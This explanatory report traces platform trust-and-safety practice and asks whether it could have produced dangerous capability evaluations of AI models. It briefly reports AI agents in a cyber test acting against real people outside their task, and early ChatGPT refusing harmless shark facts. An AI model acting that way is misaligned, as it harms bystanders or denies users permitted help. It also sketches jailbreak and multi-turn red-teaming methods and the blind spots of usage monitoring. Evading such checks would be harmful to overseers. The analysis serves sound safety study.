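# Platform trust and safety and the assessment of dangerous AI capabilities

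## What does a platform trust-and-safety team do, and what is a dangerous capability evaluation?

Trust and safety is the work of writing, applying and revising an online service's rules on harmful content and conduct. In *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, Jeff Allen, a former data scientist at Facebook, tells Jackson (2025) that he remembers the name starting around 2000, probably at eBay, where buyers feared that a seller would take their money and ship nothing. Marketplaces, social networks, dating apps and makers of smart-home devices now employ trust and safety staff. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 of these workers for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* and point out that most people in the field are not content moderators. Many write policy, investigate abuse or work with the engineers who build the product.

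A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm if someone, or the model itself, tried. AI companies and government institutes run these tests, often before anyone has suffered the harm in question. Some platform-safety staff later went to work for AI companies, which raises the question of whether their old way of working alone could have led to these tests.

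### One post, from rule to appeal

A moderation manual that leaked in 2012 from a contractor that reviewed posts for Facebook includes the example of a user who announces a plan to stab a named woman at a fraternity party. The manual was the contractor's approximation of Facebook's rules, but it is detailed enough to show how the review process worked.

Someone has to write the rules before moderators can apply them. In 2008 Facebook's moderators had about one page of things to delete, and they were mostly trained to remove whatever felt bad. Dave Willner, an early member of the team, wrote most of a 15,000-word replacement in 2009. He reasoned that forty college students told to delete racist speech would not agree on which speech was racist, so the new rules had to name things a reviewer could observe. For threats, the policy team under Jud Hoffman chose four details: time, place, method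 and target. A post with any three of them counted as credible. The stabbing post has a method, a target and a place, so it counts as a credible threat. A vow to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve does not, because nobody could carry it out. According to *Content Moderation Simulation*, a training exercise from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), companies often keep a public version of a rule that outlines how users should behave and an internal version that explains how to decide particular cases.

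Next, the company has to find the post. Another user may report it, choosing a category such as threats, nudity or spam from a menu. Around 2016, Facebook's users flagged more than a million items a day, and the great majority broke no rule. A classifier, a program trained to recognise likely violations, may also flag the post before anyone complains. Classifiers have taken over much of this work. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's head of integrity, reported in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that, of the hate speech Facebook removed, the company had found over 97% before a user reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the measure.

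The flagged post then waits in a queue. In the mid-2010s, insults and nudity went to a large pool of reviewers, many of them at outside firms in India or the Philippines, while threats of violence and suicide went to supervisors and specialists. Lawyers and policy staff at headquarters handled cases the specialists could not settle. A front-line reviewer could confirm the violation, clear the post or escalate it. Facebook often gave one item to several reviewers and had a supervisor check it if they disagreed.

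If the reviewer confirms the violation, Facebook removes the post and notifies its author. In a case like this one, it may also call the police. A second removal might lead to a one-day suspension, and further removals might lead to a permanent ban. The author can appeal. As late as 2018, Facebook heard appeals only over the loss of a whole profile or page, but the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* from Meta, Facebook's parent company, now includes figures for appeals against the removal of individual pieces of content and for content the company restored.

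After that, the rule itself may change. The leaked manual that contains the stabbing example also lists changes from the previous version, including one to the threshold for credible threats, the rule that catches the stabbing post. Other changes dealt with Kurdish flags and with screenshots that reveal personal information. Governments, journalists, advocacy groups and users all push for such changes, and a team's own failures also prompt them. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees recalled the Islamic State execution videos of 2014 and 2015. His team kept removing copies while users uploaded more, until he and his colleagues asked the engineers for a tool that would find every match at once.

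### Before publication, after a report, or by searching

Platforms can step in at different moments, and the differences matter for any argument about looking backward.

Software does nearly all of the review that happens between upload and publication. The standard example is PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool for recognising images of child sexual abuse. It turns an image to greyscale, lays a grid over it and assigns a number to each square. The numbers form a signature that changes little when the picture is slightly altered, and the platform compares it with the signatures of images that investigators have already catalogued, about 720,000 of them by the mid-2010s. YouTube's Content ID does something similar for copyrighted material. Most other review at that time happened after publication, when a user reported something, as with the stabbing post above. Staff also sometimes searched published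 material without waiting for a complaint. In 2016 they did this mostly for terrorism. Facebook had teams that removed the posts of known terrorists even when the posts themselves were harmless. Better classifiers have since made such searches routine for hate speech and much else.

People in the field call this searching "proactive" because no user had to complain first. The search still starts from a written rule, usually one written after earlier abuse, and image matching needs a file that somebody has already found. For this report, it is more useful to distinguish reactive work, which responds to harm or abuse already observed, from anticipatory work, which starts from a reasoned account of a harm that nobody has observed yet. By this definition, even a very fast search for posts by a known terrorist group is reactive.

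### Prevalence

Rosen's 97% is a share of the hate speech that Facebook removed, so it excludes posts that nobody found. To account for those, platforms estimate prevalence, the share of views (or, for a chatbot, of conversations) that contain rule-breaking material. Facebook (2019) compared the method to measuring a pollutant in the air. Staff draw a sample of views, and reviewers label whether the content in each one breaks the rules. Because the sample is of views, a post with a million views is a million times more likely to appear than a post with one. The estimate includes posts that no one reported, posts that reviewers wrongly cleared and posts that were removed too late.

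Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook as 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 20 of every 10,000 views. The prevalence was 0.15% to 0.16% at the end of 2025, and Meta attributed the rise to world events.

Such numbers take a lot of labelling to produce, since violations are rare and a plain random sample consists mostly of posts that break no rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to sample more heavily where the risk or the audience is large, correct for the uneven sampling when calculating prevalence, and have a language model do the labelling. The labels still depend on how people interpret the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the measured prevalence of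 nudity on Instagram appeared to go up when Meta changed its reviewers' training in late 2025. A category also has to be defined before anyone can measure its prevalence, which is one of several reasons the method has trouble with harms that nobody has encountered.

### Testing what a model can do

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model has an ability that could do great damage, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to build a weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguished these evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model has a propensity to use its abilities harmfully. The paper focused on very large harms, on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

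A recent example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute built for models to attack. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help and without a deliberately planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally stop misuse, to find out what the models were able to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest in a little over five hours and for about $50 of computing. It also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is therefore good evidence of a skill,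 obtained without anyone losing data, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a well-defended company.

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, what steps they would take, and what they lack. For network intrusion, it might describe a criminal gang that has money and a target but no skilled hackers. Testers can then check whether the AI supplies the missing hacking skills.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools. To measure it, a researcher might set two groups of novices the same problem, give one group the model and the other only a search engine, and compare the results. Zero Energy did not measure uplift in this sense, because the models worked alone and there was no second group.

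A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company must add protections or hold back a model. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes Its First AI Model With Critical Hacking Abilities*, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, on its own, find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected real systems. A model also reaches it if it can carry out a whole attack on a hard target when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach this threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

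These tests are still not reliable guides to the future. Testers have to draw abilities out of a model, and they can fail. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step made it significantly better at some tasks. An evaluation at release would have scored it too low. The same paper lists unknown threat models as another limit, because nobody writes a test for a route to harm that nobody has thought of. The tests can also cause harm. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one test acted against real people outside the task.

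### Two meanings of red teaming

Red teaming can mean deliberately trying to make a system fail or trying to find out what harm it could do. The two exercises can give very different impressions of the same model.

In one kind of test, the tester already has a rule and checks whether the model will break it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that on a set of jailbreak tests, which use trick prompts to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This resembles platform moderation, which also involves a policy, attempts to violate it, and a rate at which violations get through.

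In the other kind, the tester wants to learn what the model can do, and there may be no rule yet. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside red teamers tested whether it could help with cyberattacks or buy certain chemicals. The results could inform a policy or a decision not to release the model.

Astra did well on OpenAI's refusal tests with its safeguards on, and when they were off it broke into the hardest network the AI Security Institute had built. Both kinds of test are called red teaming, so a company can truthfully say it "red-teamed" a model for years without ever having tested what the model could do. To understand the history of these assessments, one needs to know which kind of red teaming a team was doing.

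### The claim, and a quarrel over a word

Enforcement means detecting breaches of a written rule and responding to them. The claim to be tested is that enforcement deals with what has already happened, so it could not have produced assessments of harms that nobody had seen.

The account of the stabbing post gives considerable support to the claim about enforcement, and so do people who were there. Danielle Citron, a law professor who began advising Twitter and then Facebook in about 2009, told Jackson that the early conversations were about defining stalking or hate speech, and came "largely, after stuff happened". One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that nobody in the job could foresee everything.

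Practitioners nevertheless dispute the word "reactive". Allen, who worked on Facebook's integrity teams and now leads research at the Integrity Institute, an association of people who do this work, told Jackson that it looks reactive only from outside. In his experience, some employees have usually been warning about a problem for a long time but cannot get the company's attention until it becomes a public scandal. Allen has an interest in defending his profession, but Citron, who was never an employee, described much the same thing at Google, where staff pressed for action on stalking and on intimate images posted without consent, and executives refused.

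This is a fair correction, and Allen's account does show that companies were slower than their own staff. But the abuse that worried Google's staff was already happening to people. Employees who notice a harm while it is small and are ignored are ahead of their company, but they are still working from something they have observed. We would need separate evidence to know whether the staff also foresaw harms that had no victims at all.

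Backward-looking enforcement is weaker evidence of what trust-and-safety teams could have produced. The inference holds only if enforcement was all the teams did, or if it left them unable to do anything else. Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) argues that the most important decisions in content moderation are made when the system is designed, before any individual case. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees also analysed risks and tested new products for flaws, and TSPA's *Trust & Safety Fundamentals* has a chapter on considering harms before they occur. A team could do all that and still never think to ask whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but backward-looking enforcement would not be enough to explain why. The explanation would have to lie in the team's expertise, its instructions or its standing in the company.

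## How did trust-and-safety people and routines enter AI companies?

Dave Willner, who wrote most of Facebook's 15,000-word rulebook in 2009, became OpenAI's first head of trust and safety in February 2022. He is the clearest case of someone bringing platform experience to an AI company. But OpenAI had been policing the use of its models since 2020, when Willner still worked at Airbnb, so it is unclear how much of the practice he brought with him.

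### The people who moved

Willner started at Facebook in 2008 by helping users reset their passwords, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's short biography, *Dave Willner*. He joined the original team of moderators, wrote the rules, and built the team that maintained them. He left in 2013, advised several start-ups, and moved to Airbnb in 2015 to build its Community Policy team. He left Airbnb in 2021 and consulted for OpenAI before taking the permanent job.

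He held that job for about seventeen months. NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* gives the strain on his family life as his reason for leaving in July 2023, and TheWrap's *OpenAI's Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* adds that he planned to stay on as a policy adviser. He has since co-founded Zentropi, which, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Dave Willner*, makes a small language model for classifying content.

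In *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI*, a talk given the year after he left OpenAI, Willner (2024) described a "movement of trust and safety professionals" from social media into AI. He thought AI companies had realised they could learn from platforms. He also said that when GPT-4 became available inside OpenAI in August 2022, he and some of the engineers gave it a written content policy and asked it to sort examples under that policy. Within a week or two, its decisions matched his more than 90% of the time.

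That figure measures agreement with one man, and he gave no details of the test. He recalled much lower agreement among people at Facebook, where twelve employees who had spent a year reporting images of child sexual abuse agreed only about 40% of the time when they classified such images separately. GPT-4 needed the same kind of detailed rulebook as Facebook's reviewers.

Willner also sees moderation in how models are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Somebody therefore has to sort good answers from bad ones, which is the task moderators find so hard. Willner said that when ChatGPT first launched, it would not tell users facts about sharks, because OpenAI had taught it that violence was bad.

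Some of the work was new to him, though. Red-teaming a chatbot can involve arguing with it over many turns until it complies, rather than just trying to slip something past a filter as testers do on a social network. He also thought that regulators had concentrated too much on long-term questions and too little on abuse that was already happening, such as the use of open-source image models to make child sexual abuse material. He stressed that biological risk mattered too. One might expect these priorities from someone who had spent sixteen years dealing with abuse that had already reached users.

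Jacob Klein took a different route to Anthropic. RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*, a speaker biography, lists a job at Google, where he wrote strategic risk assessments for senior leaders and designed the company's approach to countering violent extremism. He then built the trust-and-safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and now heads threat intelligence at Anthropic. His team investigates real misuse of Anthropic's models and uses the findings to improve its safeguards. It also looks for new ways around those safeguards, which is red teaming of the safeguards rather than of the model's abilities. Klein's job at Google, however, shows that a platform career can include assessing risk as well as removing content.

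AI companies have also hired outside expertise. ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up, maintains a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired it to direct users to crisis support when they show signs of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) describes the firm's plan to do something similar for people who show violent extremist tendencies. The service would combine a specialised chatbot with referrals to human services. The Christchurch Call, an anti-extremism initiative formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand, would give guidance.

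Extremism support was a possible future project for ThroughLine, a crisis contractor for OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not involve the AI companies hiring extremism specialists. ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, had no release date and called the work something the firm would "like to move toward". The first version of the story said that extremist users "will be directed" to the new support. *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026), which carried a later version, said they "could be directed in the future".

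The same reports mention that AI companies, like platforms before them, now have to decide whether to call the police about a user as well as ban them. In February 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had banned a person who carried out a deadly school shooting but had not informed the authorities. The Canadian government threatened to intervene.

The specialists AI companies recruited in 2026 were weapons experts. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported that Anthropic had advertised for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives" and that OpenAI had a similar job. According to Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists*, the Anthropic policy manager would write and monitor the rules for how models answer questions about these weapons, and respond to signs of escalation in real time. Those duties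 resemble a platform policy manager's, but the job also requires knowledge of chemical weapons and explosives that people don't gain from moderating a social network.

### OpenAI's rules before it had a head of trust and safety

In June 2020, OpenAI opened its API, which lets outside developers build products on its models. In the launch announcement, OpenAI promised to cut off developers for "obviously harmful use-cases" and named harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), all of which were familiar from social media. It also said it was starting with a private trial partly because it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology.

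OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company ran the service over the next two years. Staff reviewed each developer's intended use of the model. They also set token quotas, which cap how much text an application can process, and rate limits, which cap how quickly it can make requests. If a use was unfamiliar, they might try it with a few customers first.

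OpenAI introduced one of these measures, a limit on the length of text a model could produce, because people running past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then piloted longer outputs and found that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. Staff came to think that short posts, which could amplify misleading material, might be the larger danger.

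Facebook reviewed posts that were already public, whereas OpenAI at first asked developers what they intended to do and then had to judge a product that might have no users yet. Reviewers were partly anticipating misuse, although they could draw on many known kinds of abuse.

The company later moved closer to the platform model. By March 2022 it had dropped the waiting list for the API, citing greater confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. It had also built its own classifiers to find content that broke its policy. The examples it listed were erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, which are also typical categories in social networks' rules.

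OpenAI used these classifiers to check what its models produced and also to remove material from the next model's training data, which a social network has less need to do. A moderation category could therefore affect what a future model learned as well as what a user was allowed to see.

### AI Dungeon

The best-documented early test of OpenAI's enforcement involved AI Dungeon, a game in which a player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched the game in December 2019. In *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, Simonite (2021) reported for WIRED that OpenAI gave Latitude early access to a more powerful model, GPT-3, in the summer of 2020 and used the game in its own marketing.

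A new monitoring system then revealed that some players were typing words that caused the game to produce sexual stories about children. A Techdirt case study credits the discovery to OpenAI's moderation of the game. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one".

Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it could either build its own filters in a very short time or use OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. OpenAI was its only supplier of language models at the time, and Latitude believed it might be shut down. It chose to build its own filters. On 26 April 2021, it began testing a system to block sexual content involving minors without telling its players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was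 changing the face of AI-generated content*. Latitude wrote its account for customers who were angry about the filter, so it had a reason to stress the pressure from OpenAI.

It is unclear whether OpenAI already had a rule against this material. Utah Business describes the stories as violations of OpenAI's terms of service. Latitude recalls that OpenAI changed its content policy during the dispute to prohibit them. If Latitude is right, OpenAI did what platforms ordinarily do when staff find abuse, which is to write a rule against it and start enforcing the rule. Either way, OpenAI was responding to something users had already done.

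Unlike a platform, OpenAI enforced the rule by putting pressure on the developer, Latitude, which then had to control the players. Latitude promised to keep allowing consensual adult content, violence and profanity. This made filtering harder, because a program had to separate one kind of sexual story from another in text that a model could write in almost any style.

### Did platform staff bring enforcement with them?

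The dates suggest that Willner did not introduce trust-and-safety routines to OpenAI by himself. OpenAI threatened to cut off abusive developers in June 2020, well before he left Airbnb. He had been head of trust and safety for only about a month when OpenAI published *Lessons learned* in March 2022. Its eight authors included Miles Brundage, who worked on policy research, and Jan Leike, who led research on alignment. Willner is not listed as an author or in the long acknowledgements.

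He may still have had some influence. He became a consultant some time in 2021, and an acknowledgements list doesn't reliably show who did the work. Other employees may also have had platform experience. OpenAI could have borrowed ideas without hiring anyone, since social networks publish their rules and had been arguing about them in public for a decade. The launch announcement mentions astroturfing, which suggests that someone at OpenAI had been following those arguments.

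Latitude, a small games company, began banning accounts without being told to. Before OpenAI's warning, its staff had already banned players whom they found using the game to generate sexual content about children, according to a copy of the WIRED report in the AI Incident Database. This is only one example, and Latitude's staff may have learned from other online games. But it fits the explanation that a company that opens a service to strangers will soon find some of them doing things it cannot tolerate, and that banning them is an obvious response.

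By OpenAI's own account, it wrote its first guidelines around dangers that research had led it to expect, such as political deception and malware, then revised its methods after meeting abuse that it had not expected or had thought would be rarer. Much of the enforcement therefore developed through contact with users. Some of the people who wrote the account had worked on the forecasts, so they were not neutral about where the system came from, but they were probably not trying to flatter themselves when they admitted that the forecasts had been incomplete.

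It is therefore too strong to say that platform veterans brought enforcement as a whole to OpenAI. It is more accurate to say that they brought skill in writing policies. OpenAI conceded that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it lacked clear policies. Willner had spent most of his career writing such policies, and he applied that skill in his work with GPT-4. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI needed a platform veteran before it would ban anyone.

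Links with the platforms grew later. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) described how the company had followed a lead from Meta and banned ChatGPT accounts linked to an influence operation of Chinese origin. The operation had used OpenAI's models to write posts on both sides of divisive American political questions, for networks including X and Bluesky.

### Who got the work in 2023

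Willner described platform staff moving into AI, but ActiveFence, a company that sells safety services, gave advice to trust-and-safety workers who were losing influence inside their own companies. It recalled that in early 2023 a manager at a large multinational had set aside money for generative AI safety, then learned that a new "responsible AI" department had taken over the job. ActiveFence said it had since seen the same thing happen to numerous trust-and-safety leaders at major technology companies.

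By its account, the new teams consisted largely of machine-learning engineers, product managers and people who had worked on fairness and bias. They knew how models worked but had less experience with suicide, child exploitation or users who deliberately evade a filter. The trust-and-safety teams knew more about these problems than about the models. One such team bought AI safety services that it did not fully understand, refused to introduce the suppliers to the company's AI safety team for fear of being cut out, and ended up off the project. A senior trust-and-safety executive at another corporation did not know which department was responsible for AI safety.

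These stories need some caution because ActiveFence names no company or manager. It was also selling to both kinds of team, so it stood to gain if trust-and-safety departments kept their budgets. ActiveFence described a more encouraging case too, in which a large technology platform was setting up a red team within trust and safety to test generative AI for the whole company.

The two accounts can both be true. Willner pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups still building their organisations, while Google was a huge company that already owned social media services. A start-up without a trust-and-safety department had to hire people to create one, whereas a large company could leave its existing department unchanged and give the new technology to another team. If that happened often, the fact that a company employed experienced platform staff would be weak evidence that they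 worked on its AI models.

### Two uses of the word "safety"

This history is hard to trace partly because people use the word "safety" to mean different things. On a platform it is usually short for "trust and safety" or "community safety" and covers problems such as pornography, racism and harassment. Many AI safety researchers use it to mean keeping very capable AI systems under control or preventing a catastrophe.

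In September 2022, Yitz complained about the overlap on LessWrong, an online forum where many such researchers post. *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater* (Yitz, 2022) argued that companies blocked offensive text and images mainly to protect themselves from liability, then presented this as AI safety. Yitz reasoned that companies should not release a model that really was dangerous. Yitz also argued that users who met pointless refusals would conclude that AI safety meant censorship and stop listening to people worried about human extinction. Yitz wanted separate terms for the different kinds of work.

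One reader replied that they had only recently learned that platforms already used "safety" as a technical term, and suspected that the two meanings had been mixed up by accident. The reader also thought that some people entering the field were blurring the distinction, either because they were confused or because the nearer problems were easier to work on or more politically convenient.

The post is weak evidence of public opinion because Yitz relied on a small selection of tweets. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared, objected that the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics was much older and wider than anything a content filter could cause. The post is better evidence that people in the field were confusing the two kinds of work. Yitz cited OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 alongside its ban on generating realistic faces with DALL-E, an image model.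 OpenAI staged the GPT-2 release in 2019 because it feared misuse that nobody had yet seen, whereas faked pictures of real people had been circulating online for years.

News reports also mixed the meanings. In its story on Willner's resignation, NDTV said that trust-and-safety departments try to limit hate speech and misinformation and, in the next sentence, that fears of AI running out of control had risen. A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had lost the person in charge of keeping AI under control.

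There is still confusion about what "AI safety" means. In *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, tells students that the term means different things to four communities (Stamos, 2026). Alignment researchers ask whether AI will kill us, fairness researchers ask whether it discriminates, security specialists ask how someone could hack it, and trust-and-safety staff ask how people are misusing it. Stamos also says that trust and safety has decades of experience with problems that the AI safety field "is just discovering".

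Stamos has a good case when it comes to abuse such as deepfake fraud. But in his lecture's chart of company safety frameworks, he also puts chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks under "Misuse / T&S". By that classification, a test of whether a model can help a terrorist make a nerve agent counts as trust and safety, because a human would be misusing the model. Stamos was sorting risks by who causes the harm, which is a reasonable way to organise a course, but his chart doesn't show which department first thought of testing for them.

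## Why does a record of enforcement say little about a capability nobody has misused?

An enforcement record is a collection of decisions, such as a reviewer's finding that a post broke a rule or a company's ban on an account. Each decision requires that somebody wrote a rule, a user broke it, and a person or a program noticed. If nobody has misused a capability, there is no breach to record, and usually nobody has written a rule about it or knows what a breach would look like.

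### From a rule to a number

A rule needs a category, and people work out what belongs in it by looking at examples. Even with plenty of examples, they can disagree. The twelve Facebook employees who agreed only about 40% of the time on images of child sexual abuse were sorting material for PhotoDNA's databases, and Willner said agreement was worse in most other areas. When Facebook first sent nudity review to India, it told reviewers to remove a list of things plus anything else that was sexually explicit. A reviewer soon began taking down photographs of people kissing and holding hands.

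Willner gave the 40% figure from memory, and its meaning depends on how Facebook counted. If it means that all twelve people chose the same label, each of them could have been choosing the usual label about 93% of the time, since 0.93 to the twelfth power is roughly 0.4. If it means that any two of them agreed only 40% of the time, the sorting was very poor. Either way, they had the images in front of them. Reviewers applying a rule against "giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon" before anyone has received such help would have no past cases for comparison, and they might well disagree about whether a textbook account of how viruses enter cells should count.

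The next step is to automate the rule. Platforms have used machine-learning classifiers for moderation since around 2016, according to Bernard's *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025). A conventional classifier learns to predict what a human reviewer would decide, and Willner said it needs thousands or tens of thousands of examples of human decisions to do so. Whenever the rule changes, people have to label new examples, so the software, he said, was often enforcing something other than the current policy. If a harm has never happened, there are no examples of it to label.

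Finally, the company adds up the results, usually as prevalence, which counts views of violating posts rather than the harm they cause. If two posts break the same rule and get the same number of views, they count equally, even if one hurts someone's feelings and the other gets someone killed.

A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team makes a related point in Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*. Platforms built ever more elaborate ways to detect abuse, all to make one yes-or-no decision about whether content broke the rules. Some of the best signals had little to do with a post's content. A misinformation classifier might look mainly at how quickly people were resharing a post. That works well on a social network, but only once the post has begun to spread, and most chatbot conversations involve a single user, so there is no resharing to measure.

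The author now works for a company that evaluates AI models, and so has some reason to make the old approach look crude. Platforms consider severity when they handle a case, as Facebook did with threats of violence, but most of that information is lost when they report the cases as a percentage. A platform also never needs to ask whether a user was capable of writing a post, because the post already exists, whereas people assessing an AI model often want to know what it is able to do.

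### When a language model applies the rule

Part of this account is going out of date. A language model can apply a written policy without thousands of labelled examples, as Willner found when he tried GPT-4. The system responds immediately to edits, he said, so a policy writer can test several versions and compare the results. He likened drafting under the old method to astrology, because writers had to guess how moderators would react to their words. *Automating Content Policy*, the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a later talk by Willner, describes systems that can run millions of classifications in an hour.

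Platforms are adopting AI moderation quickly. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta has replaced about half of its requests for human review with language models and plans to exceed 90% for some kinds of content. Meta says that in its tests the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations, though some employees think the company is moving too fast. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that AI cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%. The older approach matched names, while the new models also consider profile details and posting patterns.

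These systems largely remove the need for fresh labels and the delay that came with them. A company also no longer needs a history of abuse before it can automate a rule, so it can enforce rules against things that have never happened. It could write a rule against helping someone make a virus more contagious, give it to a language model, and have the model checking conversations the same day.

Someone still has to think of the virus, because a system that reads policies doesn't identify missing ones. A rule against misuse that hasn't happened yet is also harder to test. Meta could compare its models with human reviewers because it had an enormous supply of real posts. A company with no real cases has to invent some, and learns only whether the model recognises the kind of attack its own staff imagined. Even if the rule works perfectly, the resulting count covers only what users asked for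 and received, and leaves out what the model could have told someone who asked in a better way.

### Looking for patterns without a category

Another approach is to search for patterns before choosing categories. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system Anthropic built to do this with conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot service. A model first summarises what each conversation is about. Software then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar summaries close together, and groups them. A model writes a title for each group and arranges the groups under broader headings. An analyst can browse the result without deciding in advance what to look for. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy.

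For ordinary research, Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts, which protects users' privacy. Anthropic turns that protection off for safety investigations and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts.

Clio found abuse that a reviewer reading one conversation at a time would have missed. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and the company removed them. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

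Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected uses of Claude. In October 2024 the company released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and its staff accepted that they could not foresee everything people would do with it. They ran Clio on a large sample of conversations with this version and used the findings to refine their safety measures. They did the same for political conversations before that year's American elections. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already prohibited.

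An analyst using Clio doesn't need to start with a category, which is an improvement. But people must already be having many conversations of the harmful kind, and the analyst must recognise the group as harmful when Clio displays it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse", and that it cannot prove that something is absent. Clio can greatly shorten the time between the first abuse and the company's response, but if nobody has used a capability, there are no conversations about it for Clio to group.

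Clio has one advantage over testing, since it could find a widespread abuse that no tester had imagined. But it is weak on harms that are rare or have not begun, which are the harms that dangerous capability evaluations are meant to address.

### No incidents in 100 million conversations

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's users have a billion conversations a day. Its staff check a random sample of 100 million and find nobody getting help with a weapon. How much would this impressive monitoring prove?

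If the true share of such conversations is *p*, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* still reasonably compatible with an empty sample is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is very close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With a sample of 100 million, *p* could be as high as 3 in 100 million. With a billion conversations a day, that would be 30 daily, or about 11,000 a year.

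This would be an excellent result for spam, but it is not very reassuring for help with a weapon, where one successful conversation might be enough. To lower the limit to one a day, the staff would have to check three billion conversations and again find nothing.

The calculation also assumes that the checkers recognise every case. If they recognise only a fraction *s* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*sn*). Checkers who catch one case in ten could be missing 300 a day. If the dangerous conversations don't resemble anything the checkers have been told to look for, *s* is zero and finding no cases in the sample sets no limit.

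A company could afford to check every conversation. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio on 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so a billion would cost about $490,000 at the same rate. Checking everything would remove the sampling problem but not the recognition problem. A larger budget would help with recognition only if the company spent it on people who know what a dangerous conversation looks like.

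In statistics, the "missing mass" is the total probability of everything that has not yet turned up in a sample. The Good–Turing estimator approximates it by dividing the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once by the size of the sample. If a million abuse reports include 200 kinds of abuse that each appear once, then roughly 0.02% of future reports should be of a kind not yet seen. This works well when there are many rare kinds. However, *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no estimator can get the missing mass approximately right, as a proportion of its true size, for every possible distribution.

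An analyst with a thousand observations could be in either of two worlds. The chance that any one observation shows something new is one in a million in the first world and one in 100 million in the second. In both, a thousand observations will almost certainly contain nothing new, so the analyst would have the same data and have to give the same estimate. That estimate would be wrong by a factor of ten or more in at least one of the two worlds.

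The proof is about proportional error. The analyst in either world can correctly say that new things are very rare, and that would be enough if every incident did about the same amount of damage. The proof also assumes that the observations keep coming from an unchanging source. This makes the task easier than monitoring an AI service, where both the users and the model change.

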